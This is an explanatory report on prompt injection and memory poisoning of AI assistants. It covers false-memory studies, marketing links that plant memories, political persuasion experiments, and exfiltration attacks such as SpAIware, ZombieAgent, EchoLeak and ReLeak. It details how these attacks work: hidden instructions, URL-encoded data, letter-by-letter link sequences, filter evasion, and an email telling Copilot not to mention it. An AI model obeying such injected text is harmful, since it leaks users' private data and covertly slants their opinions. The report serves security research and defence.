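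These rates cover only attacks that had already worked in the simulation, so they don't show how often injection succeeds overall. On Claude's website, for example, all six agent-action attacks worked, although the same method had succeeded with only 6.5% of agent-action goals in the main test. If the simulation is faithful, nearly all of the selected attacks should also work on the products themselves, and on three of the products they did. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories even though the feature was on, and at other times reported saving a memory that did not appear in the list.

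The check shows that a document could plant a false memory in the real ChatGPT and Claude. It tested only storage, so the retrieval and usage rates come only from simulations.

Another experiment shows how much the rates depend on the product around the model. The researchers ran three models in setups that imitated ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and document format. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude's rate rose from 36% in the Claude-style setup to 77% in the ChatGPT-style one. OpenAI could therefore change GPT-5.5's injection rate considerably without retraining it, and any later change to the product makes the published figure less reliable.

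### GhostWriter and assistants that read email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) reports similar tests of an attack called GhostWriter. The tests used a simulated office assistant that processes incoming emails and calendar invitations without the user opening or uploading anything. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

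The study tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, and repeated every test five times. On average, the systems stored about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% later changed what the assistant did. As described, the 60% figure seems to cover only memories the system had retrieved. If so, the share of all planted memories that changed what the assistant did would be somewhat lower, since retrieval sometimes failed.

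The storage rate is high because most of these systems save whatever they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform their input before saving it, scored below 100%. *MemPoison* (2026) had already criticised earlier research for assuming that assistants store their input directly, when many real systems select and rewrite it. The 98% rate is therefore a poor estimate for consumer chatbots that select what to save.

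ExpeL was also the least likely to act on a false memory, with rates of 28–63% depending on the model. It stores records of how it completed past tasks and uses them as examples, not as facts about the user.

Torres and colleagues also ran a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, through the same systems. The systems stored it about as often as they stored the GhostWriter messages, but it changed later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases. It was not written to match a future request, so the systems seldom retrieved it. This supports Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that a stored memory has little effect unless it fits what the user asks later.

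The assistants in this study worked in a simulated office and ran on small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues also proposed a defence and tested it on the same scenarios.

### MINJA and its critics

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an earlier, often-cited attack. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared among many users. The attacker asks a series of seemingly normal questions that lead the agent to store misleading records, which then affect its answers to other users.

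MINJA's reported success rates were over 95% for storing false memories and, on most datasets, over 70% for changing later answers. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these figures came from idealised conditions, in which the agent had few genuine memories. They tested the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, using false memories that directed it to one patient's data when staff asked about another.

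With an empty memory, the attack worked in 62% of cases on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero. The agent retrieved only the three records most similar to the question, so genuine records could take the place of false ones or give the model a correct example to follow.

The evidence for this criticism is limited, because Sunil and colleagues used only one pair of patients and one question. They describe 50 versions of the attack, but a 6.67% success rate would fit one success in 15 attempts, so the exact figure may rest on very few runs. The experiment still shows that an attack that works on an empty memory can succeed far less often once the agent has real records on the same subject.

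In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, by contrast, genuine memories usually made little difference to whether an assistant stored a false one. But those tests measured only storage, and the genuine memories were not chosen to compete with the false one. A user whose assistant has already stored their preference for another brand of heat pump might be harder to mislead, though a consumer preference is very different from a patient record.

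MINJA's results also apply less well to personal chat assistants, because each memory store normally belongs to one user. Torres and colleagues point out that an attacker would need the victim's login to use MINJA against such an assistant. The closest case in a consumer product is a shared account, like those in the ChatGPT and Gemini phrasing test.

### Effects that appear later

A test with a single later conversation can miss an attack that takes longer to show. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes examining 2,614 simulated sequences of steps by agents with memory, together with a colleague, Hadis Karimipour. The sequences covered four types of attack. Slow drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes gradually, and backdoor triggers, which take effect only after a particular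 request, were especially hard to detect early. Checks of one step at a time could miss both until the effects appeared in later interactions.

The 2,614 sequences are simulations, not attacks on real users, and their number does not measure how often the attacks worked. But the study does show that an assistant can behave normally for several conversations after storing a false memory, so a test that finds nothing wrong soon afterwards does not prove that the assistant's memory is free of false entries.

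Ordinary use doesn't necessarily remove a false memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested agents that processed harmless material for several rounds before receiving the request meant to trigger the planted rule. The agents could still retrieve the rule and leak private data.

A false memory can also produce new ones. If an assistant recommends a heat pump model because of a false preference, it may save a note that the user is considering it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, therefore counts the entries from the original attack separately from later entries that carry the same false content. A user who deletes the original entry may still get answers based on the later ones.

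## Steering recommendations, news and political opinion

The heat pump seller in the earlier example is invented, but real companies have tried to make assistants remember them favourably. In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. The study found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that told an assistant to remember a company or its website, typically as a trusted source. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

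Every case involved a real business rather than a hacker or scammer. The companies worked in fields such as health, finance, law and food, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained full marketing copy, with product features and selling points for the assistant to store. Another prompt promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site.

### How the buttons work

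The companies put these prompts in pre-filled links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each link begins with the address of an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, and ends with the company's prompt. When a reader clicks the button, the browser opens the assistant, usually in the reader's own account, and the assistant's website copies the prompt into the message box. Some assistants have sent the message without waiting for the reader, as Tenable found with ChatGPT in 2025. If the assistant waits, the reader can edit or delete the text.

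The prompt usually combines a request for the summary offered by the button with an instruction to remember the site in future conversations. The assistant receives both as the user's own message. If it complies, it gives the user a normal summary and stores a new memory. Microsoft demonstrated this with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's memory as a trusted source.

Browsers show a link's full address when a reader hovers over the button, so the reader can check the prompt before clicking. But few people are likely to read a long web address before asking for a summary.

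Website owners can use ready-made tools to create the links. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, the search marketer Yesilyurt (2025) introduced a method called CiteMET, which he described as "SEO for AI memory" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site ranked highly). He offered a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, a popular program for building websites. He suggested that shops use the buttons before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began. Microsoft traced the trend it had found to tools of this kind, including a CiteMET package in a public code library.

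Yesilyurt wrote that the idea was working and showed screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. These visits do not show that a stored memory caused an assistant to recommend the site, because people also follow links from ordinary AI answers.

### What Microsoft counted

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved a memory or whether the prompts changed any recommendations. It counted each wording once, however many copies it found. It looked only at links in emails, so it would have missed a button whose link nobody had emailed. Microsoft said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

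The study describes harms through hypothetical scenarios. In one, a finance director commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a memory planted weeks before. In others, an assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency to a small business owner, or fails to tell a parent about a game's unmoderated chat. In the scenario closest to politics, a user asks for the day's news and gets every story from one outlet, because the assistant has stored that outlet as the most reliable.

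Some accounts of the study missed these distinctions. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gave the number of companies as "over 50" instead of 31. It also classed the harm as having already happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

Other tests suggest some of the attempts could have worked. In the shared-account test, a planted memory made ChatGPT recommend a website first, but the attacker had typed a direct order to do so. Many of the prompts behind the buttons only describe a company as a trusted source, which may influence an answer less.

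### The marketers' reply

Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, answered Microsoft's criticism in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He agreed that hiding instructions from the user is deceptive, but argued that most buttons produce a prompt that people can see and choose to send, which he compared to bookmarking a page. Any resulting memory affects one person's assistant and does not retrain the model or change search rankings for anyone else. Markee also told bloggers not to expect much, since he knew of no evidence that the buttons directly improve a site's Google ranking or make AI systems cite it more often at scale.

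His figures from one large food blog show that readers mostly used the buttons for help with cooking. They clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, but the blog had also added written summaries to some pages and more people were using ChatGPT, so the increase doesn't show that the buttons changed what assistants recommended.

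Markee's argument is less convincing for the prompt he offers as a good example. It instructs the assistant to summarize a recipe for air fryer cod and to associate the website with expertise in such recipes for future reference. This is very similar to the prompts Microsoft counted. Someone who clicks a button marked "Summarize" has not asked the assistant to remember the site, even if that instruction appears briefly in the message box. Labeling the button "Remember this site" would be more honest.

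Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, also compared the practice to search engine optimisation and predicted that it would be "big business". A reader of his blog replied that it was more like cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. That comparison describes the mechanism better, because these links change the private settings of one person's account, whereas search optimisation competes for a place in results that many people see.

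### From a favourite brand to a political answer

The same method could in principle promote a party, a candidate or a news outlet. To change someone's opinion, the injected text has to reach their assistant, which must store it or follow it at once. The text must then influence an answer about politics, and that answer must change the person's mind. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but there appears to be no published experiment on the whole sequence.

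Reaching the assistant is the most plausible step, because a political campaign could use the same buttons as a recipe site, but there is little sign that campaigns have tried. The industries Microsoft names do not include politics or news, and none of the main aims that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages was political.

Planting opinions in an assistant's memory does not seem especially hard either. The false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests included beliefs as well as brands, and Rehberger had already made ChatGPT and Gemini record that he believed in a flat Earth.

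However, the assistant may not save a political view that someone merely mentions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up new ChatGPT accounts for two invented users, one with views typical of US Republican voters and one with views typical of Democrats. They entered short statements about abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, but ChatGPT saved none of them, even after ten repetitions. They then argued for the Democratic user's view on abortion in a longer conversation, and ChatGPT saved it after eight messages. Immediately afterwards, it saved that user's views on diversity programmes and gun control after one statement of each. Because mere mentions work so unpredictably, an attacker would probably do better to ask the assistant explicitly to remember something, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' study.

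Once ChatGPT had stored the views, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects that might reveal differences in worldview. The answers varied with each user's apparent politics, mentioning "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican user and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic user. Planted memories usually come up only in answers to related questions, but this result suggests that a stored opinion on one political issue can affect answers about another.

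This was a small study of GPT-4o, and the researchers compared the answers largely by reading them. Some of the differences could be random. The stored views also came from the account's user, not from a web page. ChatGPT may still have been loading every saved memory into every conversation, as it did when Rehberger examined it in 2024. If so, the study does not show whether a more selective system would have retrieved a view on guns for a question about the climate.

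An assistant that adapts to a false political identity might not persuade the user. If it has stored that a left-wing user is a conservative, it may choose arguments and vocabulary meant for a conservative, and the user may find the answers odd. A stored preference for a certain news outlet would be less conspicuous, because it could affect which stories the user sees without the assistant attributing any opinion to the user.

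Injected text can also affect an answer immediately, without using memory. *Prompt Inception* describes how researchers at the security company Guardio made Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, say that Musk would be the next president of the United States. They put the instruction in special characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model. They also tried hiding text in images. The text usually reached the model, but the model did not always follow it.

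As in the emoji tests, a user would probably notice the result. Steering opinion would require an answer that sounds normal but favours one side, which Guardio did not test. Its description of hidden prompts spreading political bias through Wikipedia and social media is a prediction.

### How far chatbots can shift opinions

The largest experiments on political persuasion used chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. The results show what an assistant can do under that instruction, which is a much stronger condition than having a false preference in memory.

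Lin and colleagues published one set of experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

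Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They caution that in real life people choose whether to talk to such a chatbot and hear many competing messages. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A user with a poisoned assistant would not have that warning, though it is unclear how much difference the warning made.

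*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reported even larger effects. The study involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. On average, participants moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's position compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

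Three of their other findings bear on poisoned assistants:

- **Written messages also worked.** Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The message alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points, so a slanted answer could have an effect even if the user never replies.
- **Personal information added little.** Giving the model details about the participant increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Knowing the user would therefore not help an attacker much. The main advantage of memory would be that it lasts.
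- **Factual claims mattered most.** Models were most persuasive when told to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, although the same instruction made their claims less accurate. A planted preference contains no such arguments, so the assistant would have to find or invent them.

In this study too, participants still showed 36–42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, detailed political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey.

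These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### When nobody announces the bias

A poisoned assistant would more closely resemble the model in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and told them only that they would be using an AI model. In two of the three conditions, a hidden instruction added to each of the participant's messages gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a liberal or conservative slant. The third condition used a neutral version.

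The instruction changed how often the model refused to take a position on a standard questionnaire about political views. The neutral version refused on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral model, the biased model shifted opinions significantly in its own direction. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

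Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. Participants who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but their knowledge may not be the cause, because the researchers did not assign it at random.

This experiment comes closest to a successful injection, because a hidden instruction slanted the answers without the user knowing. But the researchers controlled the whole system and repeated the instruction with every message. A real attacker would first have to get the instruction past the assistant's training and filters. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, an old model, and people may change their minds more easily about topics they have never heard of.

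*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used a more familiar subject, defence spending. Its chatbots did not disclose that they were trying to persuade participants, but they moved some of them towards higher or lower spending. Liberals more often resisted the chatbot that argued for higher spending.

Models can influence people even when they aren't told to favour one side. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 695 people had five exchanges about politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and another 240 wrote their own thoughts instead. The researchers asked the models to discuss politics but not to persuade. Roughly 20% of the Trump supporters reduced their stated support for him after the conversation, according to a summary in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

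Many people don't discuss politics with an assistant and only read a short answer. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of short answers by showing 2,004 people imitation search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Reading one moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

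As a rough calculation, suppose a planted memory influences half of the relevant conversations, about the rate for GPT-5.5 in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, and each influenced conversation moves the user's opinion by 3 points. The average shift would be 1.5 points among people whose assistants had been exposed to the attack and who later asked about the subject. This is probably too high for a single conversation, since the 50% includes weak influence and the 3 points come from models that were trying to persuade. But a memory can affect many conversations, and none of these experiments measured the effect of months of slightly biased answers.

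### Bias that shows only in comparison

Fisher's participants could sometimes tell that the model was biased, but a subtler slant may be impossible to recognise in one answer. Phan and colleagues looked for such a slant by giving models the same request about two subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. They call the difference in treatment "covert political bias".

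In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity with a list of harms, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and criticised certain laws and movements instead. Either answer might seem reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

An AI judge scored 50 pairs of subjects on sentiment consistency (whether the model uses similar language and framing for both sides) and helpfulness consistency (whether it gives useful, direct answers). Higher scores are better.

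| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The two scores are necessary because a model could treat both sides equally by refusing to say anything useful, or be helpful by writing one-sided propaganda for whichever side the user names. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, including its own, but the ranking of the models stayed the same with other judges.

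The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, describes these biases as "hard to detect in any single conversation". An injected slant would be hard to detect for the same reason. Phan and colleagues report that ordinary models' answers often looked the same as those of a model told to favour one side covertly while appearing neutral. A user who suspected a poisoned memory would have to ask about both sides and compare the answers, preferably repeating the questions with memory turned off.

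The biases in the study came from the models themselves, not from injected instructions or planted memories. The researchers did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. They used single questions, so the scores do not show how a slant might develop over a long conversation, and the subjects were mainly American and Western.

### Political cases so far

There appears to be no documented case of an outsider using prompt injection to change real users' political views. But Guardio observed a coordinated campaign that got Grok to post malicious links on X at scale. The people behind it prepared the context of a post, then asked Grok innocent questions, such as where a video had come from. This shows that outsiders have manipulated a widely used assistant in public, though the links were scams rather than political messages.

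*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly also use AI to chat with voters. They run their own chatbots, so they don't need to take over an assistant that the voter already trusts.

Someone can also mislead an assistant by publishing false articles for its search tool to find. This is not prompt injection, and neither was the battery claim that four assistants repeated in the earbuds test. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages would not stop it from repeating well-written false claims.

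The company that runs an assistant can change its politics much more directly than an outsider can. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Whoever made that change had access to the operator's instructions, which apply to every user. An outsider with a poisoned web page would have to get past the model's defences and would reach only the people whose assistants read the page.

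## Sending the user's data to an outsider

An attacker can slant an answer just by getting text into the assistant, but to steal emails or chat history, the attacker must also get the data out. Security researchers call this second step exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make such thefts possible: the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. If any of these is missing, the theft fails. An assistant that cannot communicate with the outside world might still give a bad answer or save a false memory, but the attacker does not get the user's data.

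One tool can meet more than one of the conditions. A mailbox contains private data, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. A chat assistant with memory and a web browser meets all three without any connected apps, because its memories of the user are private data too.

Current models rarely follow the crude instructions found on most web pages, so for those, Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily trick" an assistant with all three capabilities is too strong. But an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works, so Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade in security. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the capabilities. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful.

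Willison's essay lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Grok and Claude's iOS app. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data out. Willison warns that they can't do this for people who combine tools from different sources themselves.

### How a web address carries data

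In this invented example, a user has told an assistant that they live in Leeds and have £9,000 to spend on heating. The assistant then puts a picture in its answer, with this address:

`pumps.example/logo.png?town=Leeds&budget=9000`

The part of the address before the question mark identifies the server and the picture. The rest is extra information that goes to the server with the request. Websites ordinarily use it for things like search terms. Here the server can return a logo without using it, but its log now contains the user's town and budget.

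If the address is behind a link, the data leaves only when the user clicks. An image is more dangerous because the user's browser or app normally loads it as soon as the answer appears, and it can be too small or transparent to notice. An assistant with a browsing tool can also open the address itself, in which case the request comes from the company's servers rather than the user's device.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack of this last kind, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. An employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have seen the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated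 controlled tests.

### SpAIware: a memory that copied every message

Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's Mac app combined this kind of image with a planted memory. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, explains how it worked.

The user asked ChatGPT to read a hostile web page or document. Text in it made ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to add an image from the attacker's server to later answers and to put the conversation in the image's address. Whenever the app displayed such an answer, it requested the image, which sent the user's message and ChatGPT's reply to the attacker. Rehberger's video shows this with an invisible image.

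Without memory, this kind of leak ended with the chat. The planted memory extended it to new conversations, even if they contained no outside text. At the time, ChatGPT loaded every saved memory into each conversation, so the planted instruction applied whatever the subject.

OpenAI already had a defence against leaks through images. Rehberger had reported the technique in April 2023, and that December the company introduced url_safe, the check on links and images that Tenable later bypassed with Bing addresses. But the check relied on the user's software, which had to confirm with OpenAI that an image's address was safe before displaying it. The ChatGPT website did this, but the iOS app did not. Rehberger warned about the gap, yet OpenAI released its Mac and Android apps in 2024 with the same weakness.

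The same account could therefore be protected in a browser and exposed in the app. Memories belong to the account, so where the false memory was stored from made no difference. Presumably a user could have read the hostile page on the protected website and later lost data through the app, although Rehberger does not describe testing this.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the full demonstration in June 2024. His injected text stopped working in July, but he found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September.

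The fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but a web page or document could still write to memory. Rehberger also noted that url_safe still let some information through. He advised users to update their apps and to check their saved memories regularly. The checks are useful because updating an app does not remove a false memory from the account.

### ZombieAgent: connected apps and shared files

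By the time Radware tested ChatGPT in September 2025, OpenAI had restricted it to opening addresses exactly as it received them, with nothing added to the end. This would have blocked the attack in the heating example, because the attacker could not have known the town or the budget in advance.

Radware's ZombieAgent got around the rule without changing any address. The attacker supplied a set of fixed addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. The order of visits in the server's log revealed the data, even though no single address contained anything private. The method needs one visit per character, so it suits a name or a short code better than a long document.

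The instructions could reach ChatGPT through an email. The email had no effect until the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account. ChatGPT then read the inbox, followed the instructions and sent out the data before the user saw an answer. The requests carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers. Radware also tried a version in which the user's browser loaded images, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

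In another version, the instructions were in a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. Radware argues that any connected app could supply both the instructions and the data to be stolen, because services such as Google Drive, Slack and Jira contain private data as well as text written by other people.

In the persistent version, the planted rule made ChatGPT read a certain email before each answer, and that email contained the addresses to open. A second planted rule was an instruction to save any sensitive information the user mentioned to memory, so that it could be stolen later. Radware also showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT give harmful advice by altering a stored medical history.

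Radware also demonstrated how the attack could spread. ChatGPT sent the attacker email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the same instructions to each address. The recipients could become victims only if they had also connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT and asked it to work with their email.

Radware reported a 100% success rate for an improved version but did not say how many attempts it made. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains what OpenAI changed in its December 2025 fix.

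A similar weakness turned up in Claude in July 2026. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website whose links let Claude spell out information one letter at a time by moving from page to page. The order in which Claude opened the pages revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from its memories. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches. Both attacks show that a rule about individual addresses can miss information contained in the order of visits.

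### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When someone asks it a question, it searches their emails, files and Teams chats and adds relevant passages to the context window. An outsider without access to a company's Copilot can still send an employee an email, which Copilot may retrieve along with the company's own documents.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, showed that this was enough to steal data, in an attack it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the attack zero-click because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many common office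 subjects.

The attack had to pass several defences:

- **The filter on incoming text.** Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions. Aim Labs worded the email as if it were addressed to the employee and did not mention AI, and the classifier missed it.
- **The filter on Copilot's answers.** Copilot removed outside links and images written in the usual notation, but not those in a less common one. The email could therefore make Copilot add an image whose address contained the most sensitive information in the context window.
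- **The browser's list of approved sites.** The Copilot page could load images only from certain domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

EchoLeak could reach anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved for the question. It did not plant a memory, but the email would have stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could presumably have retrieved it again for another question.

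Microsoft fully fixed the flaw in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before the fix, according to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

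As the detour through Teams shows, a trusted site can forward a request to an untrusted one. OpenAI gives this as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without reading them.

### More exits since EchoLeak

On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three started with an email, but each sent the data out by a different route (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). In one, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address containing the data. In another, Copilot created a document with such an address inside, and a Microsoft background service opened it. In the third, Copilot ran code that got past the limits on its network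 access.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. The rule limiting images to approved sites applied only to the browser, so other Microsoft services could still request images from unapproved sites. This resembles the SpAIware problem, in which OpenAI's check protected the website but not the app.

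Some attacks extract data without sending it to an outside address. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes research that Check Point published in September 2026. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, an isolated environment that cannot contact other users' containers. But all the containers could reach one internal OpenAI service and leave notes there. Check Point made a victim's ChatGPT retrieve data from a connected Gmail account and leave it on this service, where the attacker's own ChatGPT session picked it up. A check on web addresses would not have detected the transfer. OpenAI has since shut down the service.

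The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Entry | Persistence | Exit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware (ChatGPT's Mac app) | Web page or document | Planted memory | Image loaded by the app | Image route closed in September 2024; memory writing left open |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Email or shared file | Planted memory in one version | Fixed addresses opened in sequence | Fixed in December 2025; method not stated |
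| Letter-by-letter links (Claude) | Web page | None | Links opened in sequence | Claude no longer follows links on fetched pages |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | No planted memory | Image request forwarded by Teams | Fixed on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | None reported | Bing, generated documents or program code | Patched between September and November 2026 |

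Most repairs whose details are known address the route by which data leaves. This is useful because ordinary software can block a request even after the model has followed the injected instruction. But the injected text can still change answers or write memories, and every new feature that fetches an address may create another route for data to leave. Cato's researchers wrote that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out".

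Developers can also be slow to fix these flaws. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that Grok was still leaking chats through a flaw its developer had known about since June.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and none has a known victim. Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak.

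Titles and headlines can suggest that an exploit has been used in real attacks when the text beneath them reports no evidence of this. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Their subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a product in real use. TechRadar's article about ReLeak says that researchers found no evidence of real attacks, although its headline mentions hackers and a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

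News coverage from September to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed theft of chat assistant users' data through injected text, but it does contain more demonstrations, including ReLeak and Check Point's. A month earlier, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* had covered CoSnitch, in which Varonis combined hostile links with a planted memory to make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has patched that too.

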